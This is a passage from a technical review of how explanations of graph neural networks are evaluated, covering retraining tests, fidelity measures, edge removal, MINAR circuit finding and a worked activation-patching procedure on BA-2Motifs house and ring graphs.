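One test of the procedure used BA-HouseGrid, where one class has houses and the other has grids. Edges were removed in three orders: motif edges first, base edges first, and at random. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell in all three. Removing base edges first works like a control edit, so the drop in that order shows that a graph's unfamiliarity alone can harm a network's predictions. After fine-tuning, removing base edges first no longer reduced accuracy. Accuracy still fell sharply in the motif-first order once 10% of the edges were gone, and it began to fall in the random order after 20%.

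In *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) instead train two networks from scratch, one on the most important edges and the other on the least important, and test both on complete graphs. High accuracy shows that the edges kept for training contain information about the label. They argue that low accuracy is inconclusive, because poor optimisation or the mismatch between training and test graphs could also cause it.

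They also found that a good result on BA-2Motifs may not carry over. PGExplainer, Luo and colleagues' explanation method, recovered both motifs for a GCN on BA-2Motifs, but it did no better than random edge scores when a third class with triangles was added.

The main objection to retraining is that it tests a different model, and an experiment by Rezaei and colleagues supports this. They used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to select important edges for a GIN, then trained both a GIN and a GCN on those edges. With 30% of the edges kept, the two networks differed widely in accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the GCN used features that the GIN did not. A newly trained network can therefore learn from edges that the original ignored.

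Retraining a network on BA-2Motifs graphs with the motif's edges deleted has a result that is known in advance. Deleting a house's six edges or a ring's five leaves the same kind of graph, so the retrained network can only guess the class. This is true whether the original network detected houses or counted edges.

Amara and colleagues reply that fine-tuning is necessary to separate the loss of information from the change in distribution. They start from the trained weights, so their network is at least related to the original. Their argument is a good defence of retraining as a check on a dataset, and they present GInX-Eval as a tool for validating ground truth rather than a routine score. But retraining doesn't show what the original weights compute, and a patching experiment must use those weights.

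Comparing the original and retrained networks' raw scores wouldn't solve this. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) warns that such comparisons are unreliable because models differ in their decision boundaries and output scales. Retraining also takes considerable computation, since GInX-Eval fine-tunes the network again at every removal level for every explanation method.

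### Different edits can give different answers

Azzolin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) proved that the available measures need not agree. For some networks and graphs, changing which edits are permitted can move a score across its entire possible range.

The test used a variant of GOOD-Motif and three methods that select a subgraph and predict from it. One set of edits could replace everything outside the subgraph with the corresponding part of another graph, and could also delete random edges. The other set only deleted a fixed number of edges outside the subgraph. Higher scores mean the selected subgraph does more to keep the prediction stable.

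| Test graphs | Method | Replacement and deletion | Deletion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training graphs | LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| Like the training graphs | GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| Like the training graphs | CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |
| Unlike the training graphs | LECI | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| Unlike the training graphs | GSAT | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| Unlike the training graphs | CIGA | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

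The top method changes in both halves of the table. The gaps between the leading methods are small compared with the variation between runs, so the new order is weak evidence about which method is better. The scores still depend on the edit, so a reader needs to know the edit to interpret them.

Azzolin and colleagues also found that Fid+ and robust Fid+ don't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. If each edge has a 30% chance of deletion, an important edge is as likely to be deleted from a long explanation as from a short one. They recommend deleting a fixed number of edges instead, based on the average graph size in the dataset. For GSAT, robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21 when the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. With a fixed number of deletions, the score fell from 54 to 34.

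They also prove that, in graph classification, the only explanation that passes the strictest test for a network that never merges different inputs, such as an ideal sum-based GIN, is the whole graph, because every edge affects the output at least slightly. We therefore can't reasonably expect a control edit in the base to leave the output exactly unchanged, so the experimenter has to compare the sizes of the changes.

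*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes between removing an edge from the graph and only blocking its messages. The two give the same result in a sum-based GIN but not in a GCN, which recalculates its degree weights when an edge disappears. In the worked graph, a one-layer GCN gives the shoulder s1 a value of 1.04 in the house. Removing s1–s2 gives 0.96, the same value as in a real ring. Blocking its messages leaves the graph unchanged but gives 0.79, a stranger activation than removal gives, because the remaining messages keep the weights they had in the house.

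The kind of removal also affected Di Mauro and colleagues' scores for trained GCNs. They built edge rankings with each kind and scored every ranking with both. On BA-2Motifs, rankings did relatively better under their own kind of removal at some numbers of layers but not others. Overall, the evidence for this advantage was inconclusive when they treated the two directions of an edge separately, but clear when they removed both together. An experimenter should therefore delete both directions and report which kind of removal the code performs.

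### Choosing edits that stay familiar

The simplest safeguard is to swap between classes that the network learned in training. A house turned into a ring is an ordinary BA-2Motifs graph, so the experimenter needs no autoencoder or retraining. But this swap removes an edge, so the change in edge count could also explain the result. Training on houses and K(2,3) avoids that problem but requires a new network. Neither swap shows whether the network has a class it predicts by default, so some tests still need a graph with no motif.

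Adding motif-free graphs to the training set makes those tests fairer. With a third class called "neither", a bare tree has a correct label. But if every graph has 25 nodes and a tree as its base, edge count alone identifies the class, because a graph has 24 edges with no motif, 25 with a ring and 26 with a house. Planting K(2,3) in half of the "neither" graphs reduces the accuracy of that shortcut to 83%, assuming equal class sizes, and also makes K(2,3) familiar. Random extra edges in the base would weaken the shortcut further.

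Adding these graphs as a third class makes the task harder and produces a different network, which may learn detectors that a two-class network would not. The experimenter should therefore add them before training the network under study, and shouldn't use the resulting network to draw conclusions about an existing one.

For a network that already exists, the best available check is an edit of equal size in the base. Suppose $D$ is +5 for the clean graph, −3 after the experimenter rewires the house into K(2,3), and +4 after a double edge swap in the base. The motif edit lowers $D$ by 8 and the base edit lowers it by 1, so 7 points remain after allowing for the general effect of an edit:

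$$D(\text{base edit}) - D(\text{motif edit}) = 4 - (-3) = 7$$

This subtraction assumes that both edits are equally strange to the network. K(2,3) contains three squares, while a base swap that keeps the tree connected creates none, so some of the 7 points could still come from the new shape. Averaging over several base edits reduces chance variation but not this bias. Each control takes one extra run of the network and no training. If the base edits move $D$ about as much as the motif edit does, the pair can't show that the loss of the motif caused the change, and the experimenter should choose another edit before patching.

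## Patching the pair and scoring the result

A pair that passes these checks can show where the network represents the difference between a house and a ring. The closest existing tool is MINAR, by He and colleagues, which corrupts only a graph's features. The two graphs in a planted-motif pair usually differ in their edges instead, which changes how patching works.

### How MINAR finds a circuit

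MINAR looks for a circuit of single neurons and the connections between them. Patching each connection separately would take one run of the network per connection, and the network that He and colleagues trained to find shortest paths has 18,240 connections. MINAR therefore estimates the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), a method from work on language models. EAP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of the loss at the neuron that receives it. It scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass.

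A GNN applies the same neurons at every node, so each connection gets one score per node. MINAR takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{EAP}_{(i,j)}(G,G') = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\left(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\,\mathcal{L}\left(\Phi_v(G), \Phi_v(G')\right)$$

Here $z_i^{\,v}$ and $z_i'^{\,v}$ are the activations of neuron $i$ at node $v$ in the clean and corrupted runs, $\psi_j$ is the receiving neuron, and $\mathcal{L}$ compares the two predictions at $v$. MINAR then averages over all pairs of graphs and takes the absolute value. A variant that needs more computation, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. He et al. used 20 steps.

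The next stage turns the scores into a circuit:

1. Take the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit.
2. Among all paths from input to output that use this connection, find the one with the largest total score.
3. Add the whole path to the circuit.
4. Repeat until $K$ connections have been chosen in this way.

Because the circuit consists of complete paths, it can run on its own as a small network. Methods that keep only the top-scoring connections often leave dead ends.

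He et al. tested MINAR on a two-layer network trained to carry out two steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. In each step, a node adds each neighbour's distance from the source to the weight of the connecting edge, and keeps the smallest result. MINAR found a circuit of 10 connections, the minimum that theory predicts. On its own, the circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the loss to about 21,871.

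This is a clear success, but the task was easy for a circuit finder. Training penalised large weights until few were left, and ranking connections by weight size found the same 10. Networks trained from four other starting points had circuits that did the same job with different neurons.

MINAR also exposed the shortcut mentioned in the background section, in the network trained on both shortest distances and reachability. The circuit had 11 connections out of 18,432 and was nearly the same as before. The reachability output was

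$$2.6463 - 0.2927 \times (\text{internal distance})$$

so the network predicts "reachable" when its internal distance is below about 9. Every node except the source starts with a distance of 1,000, which leaves unreached nodes far above that threshold. None of the 300 test graphs revealed the shortcut, but the formula suggests an input that could: a node joined to the source by a very heavy edge, which is reachable but far away.

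### Why planted motifs need structural pairs

Replacing the constant features of BA-2Motifs with zeros would corrupt houses, rings and base trees alike, and the clean and corrupted runs would differ in everything the network computes. He and colleagues suggest structural edits for the tasks of finding the nodes or edges whose removal would disconnect a graph, but in their own experiments on these tasks they removed only the nodes' position features.

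MINAR's scores need some changes for such pairs. Suppose a neuron's activation falls from 4 to 3 at the two shoulders of a house in a 25-node graph, and the slope is 0.5 at both. The score is −0.5 at each shoulder but only −0.04 when averaged over the graph. The average also discards the locations needed for comparison with the mask, so keeping one score per node is better. If the scores measure the change in $D$, the score for "house" minus the score for "ring", house-to-ring pairs and ring-to-house pairs will tend to have opposite signs, so they need separate averages.

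EAP-IG is harder to adapt because the features are identical in both graphs, so only the edge can be interpolated. Gradually reducing s1–s2 from full strength to zero would create graphs with fractional edges, which were absent from the network's training data. Ordinary patching avoids this problem and is feasible here because a BA-2Motifs graph has only 25 nodes.

No published study appears to have patched a GNN on pairs made by editing a planted motif. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) come close in *LLM Enhancers for GNNs*. They took a GCN whose node features came from a language model and swapped hidden values between its runs on two different graphs. They then compared the output with that of a causal model of the label rule after the same swap. In their graph-level task, hand-set topology helps determine the label. The part of the rule that handles substructure features matched an earlier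 layer than did the part that locates the topology.

That comparison is a stricter test than ordinary patching, because the output must change in the way the rule predicts. But the theorem behind it assumes that the network and the rule agree on every graph, and the networks were only required to reach 90% accuracy. Two related papers, *Introducing Expertise Logic into Graph Representation Learning from A Causal Perspective* (2023) and *Introducing Diminutive Causal Structure into Graph Representation Learning* (2024), use such swaps to train GNNs rather than to analyse them.

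The procedure below is therefore derived from practice with language models and from the arithmetic of message passing. The numbers come from toy networks.

### The procedure

1. **Copy the clean graph and edit the copy.** Every node keeps its number, so s1 is node 20 in both graphs. GNN libraries often merge several graphs into one batch and renumber the nodes, so s1 in the second 25-node graph of a batch becomes node 45.
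2. **Run the network on both graphs.** Store each node's vector after every layer, the pooled vector and the class scores.
3. **Choose what to copy.** It can be a node's vector, a single message or the pooled vector.
4. **Choose the edges for the patched run.** After the patch, the remaining layers can use the edges of either graph.
5. **Score the output.** Compare $D$ in the patched run with $D$ in the other two.

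Patching a node vector changes the input to every node that uses it, while patching a message changes the input to a single recipient. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) makes the same distinction for neural networks in general, between patching a component and patching one connection. Copying the vector of s1 after layer 1 changes what r, b1 and s1 itself receive in layer 2, whereas copying the message from s1 to r changes only what r receives. The clean message from s1 to s2 cannot be patched into the ring graph, because the edge that carried it is gone.

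If the classifier uses only the pooled vector, copying that vector restores the clean output exactly, whatever the network has learned. The result is a useful check on the code, but it gives no information about the motif.

For the score, $D$ is better than the probability of "house". A fall in $D$ from +5 to +3 is a fifth of the way to −5, but it lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.95. Pairs also differ in how far apart their clean and corrupted outputs are, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends dividing by that gap:

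$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $D$ is +5 in the clean run, −5 in the corrupted run and +1 after the patch, $R$ is 6/10, or 0.6. $R$ is 0 if the patch restored nothing and 1 if it restored everything, but it can be negative or exceed 1. It becomes unstable when the gap between the clean and corrupted values of $D$ is small, so the experimenter should set a minimum gap in advance and report the raw changes in $D$.

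### The house-to-ring swap, layer by layer

In the worked graph from earlier sections, deleting the edge s1–s2 turns the house into a ring. To show what can be patched, the table gives each node's value in the toy sum network for the house graph, followed by its value for the ring graph where the values differ.

| Node | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | 4 → 3 | 15 → 10 | 57 → 34 |
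| r | 4 | 17 → 15 | 66 → 54 |
| b1 and b2 | 3 | 10 → 9 | 35 → 28 |
| Base node 4 | 5 | 19 | 76 → 74 |
| The other 19 base nodes | Same | Same | Same |

Layer 1 records degrees, so only the two shoulders differ after it. The difference then spreads one step per layer, reaching the rest of the motif after layer 2, for five nodes in total, and base node 4 after layer 3, for six.

Copying clean values into the ring graph's run at all the nodes that differ fully restores the clean output only when done after the last layer. Suppose the network sums all the node values after layer 3, and $D$ rises in proportion to the total. The house graph's total is 74 higher than the ring graph's. Copying both shoulders after layer 1 recovers 20 of the 74, so $R$ is 0.27. Copying all five nodes that differ after layer 2 gives 0.59, and copying all six after layer 3 gives 1.

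The shortfall comes from the missing edge. In layers 2 and 3 of the patched run, the shoulders still receive nothing from each other. Running those layers on the house graph's edges supplies these messages, but the edges then restore part of the output by themselves:

| Shoulder values after layer 1 | Edges in layers 2 and 3 | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | Ring | 0 |
| House | Ring | 0.27 |
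| Ring | House | 0.59 |
| House | House | 1 |

An experimenter who used the house graph's edges and reported only the last row would credit the shoulder vectors with the whole effect, although the edges alone account for more than half of it. The ring graph's edges are the better default because the patched run then differs from the corrupted run only in the copied values. With the house graph's edges, the third row is the baseline to subtract.

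Patching messages splits the 0.27 further. Of the 20 points recovered, 8 come through the messages to r, 6 through those to the bottom corners, and 6 through the shoulders' own updates. The parts add up exactly because this toy network is linear, but they generally won't in a trained network.

These numbers are also a reason not to read too much into an effect that grows with depth. *Belief or Circuitry* (2026) reports the effect of patching the final position in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 pairs of prompts based on grids and rings. The normalised effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30. Part of this rise would be expected in any model, because a patch closer to the output leaves less computation that could undo it. For a GNN, the experimenter can calculate the ceiling at each layer by patching all the nodes that differ, then compare individual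 patches with it.

### Degree weights widen the spread

A GCN layer can be written as one matrix product followed by a non-linear function, in the notation of Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*:

$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\Lambda H^{(l-1)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H$ holds the node vectors, $W$ holds the trained weights, and $\Lambda$ holds the edges, each scaled by the degrees of its two nodes. A GCN recalculates this scaling when an edge is removed, so removing the edge s1–s2 changes the weight of every other message the shoulders send.

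With all inputs at 1 and no trained weights, a single GCN layer gives these values:

| Node | House | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| r | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| b1 and b2 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Base node 4 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

All five motif nodes now differ after layer 1. Node 4 also differs after layer 2, and its neighbours 1, 11 and 18 after layer 3. The numbers of differing nodes after the three layers are five, six and nine, compared with two, five and six in the sum network. An effect at r after layer 1 is impossible in a sum-based GIN but routine in a GCN, so results from the two designs are not directly comparable.

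The choice of edges for the patched run also matters more here, because it is a choice between two versions of $\Lambda$. The program should take the edges and the scaling from the same graph, because mixing them produces messages that occur in neither the clean nor the corrupted run.

### A test of the code

If a node has the same vector in both runs, copying it does not change the output, apart from rounding, for any trained weights. In the worked graph, a sum network has 23 such nodes after layer 1, 20 after layer 2 and 19 after layer 3. The experimenter can patch all of them at once and confirm that $D$ does not change.

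In a language model, activations can differ between the clean and corrupted runs even at positions where the tokens match, because attention can carry a difference to a later position in a single layer. Patching those positions can therefore affect the output. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches the matching and differing positions in separate runs and measures the effect of each. In a message-passing GNN, a difference spreads at most one step from the edit per layer, which limits the nodes that can differ.

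Before patching, the experimenter should also list the nodes that differ after each layer and compare the list with the expected one. Trained weights can erase a difference, so a shorter list is sometimes legitimate, but no extra node should appear. Several common mistakes leave a recognisable pattern:

- If only one shoulder differs after layer 1, the program probably deleted the edge in one direction only.
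- If r and the bottom corners differ after layer 1 in what should be a sum network, the layer is probably scaling messages by degree.
- If nearly every node differs, dropout may still be on, or batch normalisation may be using the statistics of the current batch. Some architectures also include a global node linked to all others, which spreads any difference across the graph within two layers.
- If the right number of nodes differ but they are the wrong ones, the numbering has shifted.

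### What removal leaves without a partner

If the corruption deletes the house's nodes, the clean vectors of r, s1, s2, b1 and b2 cannot be patched in because the corrupted graph has no matching nodes. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* excludes corruptions that change the number of tokens for the same reason. The experimenter can still patch the base nodes, but their vectors reflect only the deletion's effects on the rest of the graph. In the sum network, node 4 is the only base node whose vector differs after layer 1, because it has lost a neighbour. An effect from patching node 4 could mean that the network had passed on information about a house, or merely that it had responded to the node's lower degree.

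Deleting only the house's edges gives every clean vector a counterpart but isolates four of the five motif nodes. A value copied into s1 after layer 1 can then reach the output only through s1's own later updates and the pooling step. The patch might therefore have a small effect because the value's usual routes are gone, rather than because the network doesn't use it.

Filling the gap with zero vectors would keep the arrays the same size, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes the criticism that zeros may be values a network never produced in training. The connected 25-node tree from earlier sections is a better choice of motif-free graph.

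### Comparing the effects with the mask

A natural test is to rank the nodes or edges by patching effect and check whether those in the motif come first. Its difficulty depends on how much of the graph the motif occupies. In BA-2Motifs, a house motif has 6 of the graph's 26 edges (23%), and a ring has 5 of 25 (20%). The share is similar in BA-Shapes, where houses contain 480 of the 2,055 edges, but an explanation of one node's prediction concerns a single house, which has 0.3% of the edges.

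The earlier BA-Shapes example showed that the area under the ROC curve hides this difference. The table extends that example to other graphs. Each ranking places 5% of the non-motif edges first, then the six edges of the house, then the remaining edges. Precision here is the share of motif edges among all edges ranked up to and including the last house edge.

| Edges ranked | Motif edges | Other edges ranked first | ROC area | Precision | Average precision |
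|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BA-2Motifs graph | 6 of 26 | 1 | 0.95 | 86% | 0.73 |
| BA-Shapes, within reach of a typical node | 6 of 1,106 | 55 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.06 |
| BA-Shapes, whole graph | 6 of 2,055 | 102 | 0.95 | 6% | 0.03 |

The ROC curve uses the share of non-motif edges that are wrongly ranked high. When there are thousands of non-motif edges, that share can stay small even if many are ranked wrongly. Xiong and colleagues report results for motif edges and other edges separately on BA-2Motifs, which makes these errors easier to see.

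Patching a structural pair inflates the score further, because most nodes cannot have any effect. In the sum network, only the two shoulders can respond after layer 1, and both are in the mask. After layer 2, only the five motif nodes can respond. Any network that responds at all five would then match the node mask perfectly, even one that only adds up degrees. After layer 3, node 4 can respond too, and it counts as an error under a strict mask although it is next to the motif. The Motif Proximity score of Villia and colleagues, which measures how close an edit is to the motif, penalizes such cases less.

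If a pair differs only in the motif, scoring the patching effects against the mask doesn't test the network, because the effects reflect where the experimenter put the differences. The network can fail this test only if the pair also differs somewhere in the base.

One such pair starts from the worked house graph. The corrupted copy has a ring in place of the house and an extra base edge between leaves 8 and 17, so both graphs have 26 edges. After layer 1, the values at the shoulders and the two leaves differ between the graphs. The edge-counting network from the previous section, with $D = 5 \times (\text{total} - 76)$, gives +5 for both graphs. Copying the clean shoulder values into the corrupted run raises $D$ by 10, and copying the clean leaf values lowers it by 10. A network that ignores the base would respond to the shoulders but not to the leaves. $R$ is undefined for the edge counter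 because $D$ is the same for both graphs, so this comparison needs the raw changes in $D$.

The ROC area is a poor measure even here. Over all 25 nodes, it is 0.70 for the network that ignores the base and 0.65 for the edge counter, because the other three motif nodes tie with most of the base at zero. Of the nodes that respond, 100% are in the motif for the network that ignores the base, compared with 50% for the edge counter.

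### The same nodes, different computations

An effect from patching the shoulders doesn't show what the network computes there. The shoulders are the only nodes whose degrees changed, so patching them should have an effect whether the network detects houses or sums degrees.

The one-layer edge counter and the two-layer network from the comparison of houses with K(2,3) are toy networks that get the same scores against the mask. The two-layer network subtracts 14 from each node's value and sets negative results to zero before pooling. Its motif nodes contribute 5 in the house graph and 1 in the ring graph, while the base contributes the same to both. The scores match because, in both networks, copying a shoulder's value after layer 1 changes the output and copying any other node's value does not.

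Copying both shoulders, with the ring's edges in place, gives an $R$ of 1 in the edge counter and 0.5 in the second network. The edge counter depends only on the two degrees, while the second network also depends on which nodes are connected. A low $R$ does not prove that a network has a shape detector, since the three-layer sum network has no detector of any kind and scored only 0.27 after the same patch.

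Pairs with equal degrees separate the possibilities better. If a network trained on houses and K(2,3) uses only degree totals, it gives the same output for both graphs, so there is no gap to restore. For a network already trained on BA-2Motifs, the pair with an extra edge between two leaves serves a similar purpose without introducing an unfamiliar motif.

A network can also solve a motif task without detecting the motif. In *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, Shin, Jeong and Han (2026) used activation patching and other tools on a transformer that receives a graph as a sequence of node and edge tokens. One task was to decide which nodes belong to a ring. They report that the model gathers evidence from nodes outside rings instead of building a circuit that detects cycles. A transformer is not a message-passing GNN, but the result is a good reason to patch base nodes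 as well as cycle nodes in Tree-Cycles.

More than one set of components can also be enough to produce the same answer. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a system that outputs $x_2$ and has six components, each computing a value from two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One component computes $x_2$ directly. Another computes $x_1$, and a third computes whether exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1. Combining those two also gives $x_2$. Neither set contains a smaller one that works, so a search could stop at either.

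The score also depends on how much of the network the experimenter keeps when testing a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only a circuit's chosen connections with keeping every outgoing connection from its components, and this looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Copying a whole node vector in a GNN is similarly loose, because the copied value goes out along every edge from that node. To test the claim that s1 matters through its message to r, the experimenter should copy only that message, on pairs whose base graphs were not used in the search.
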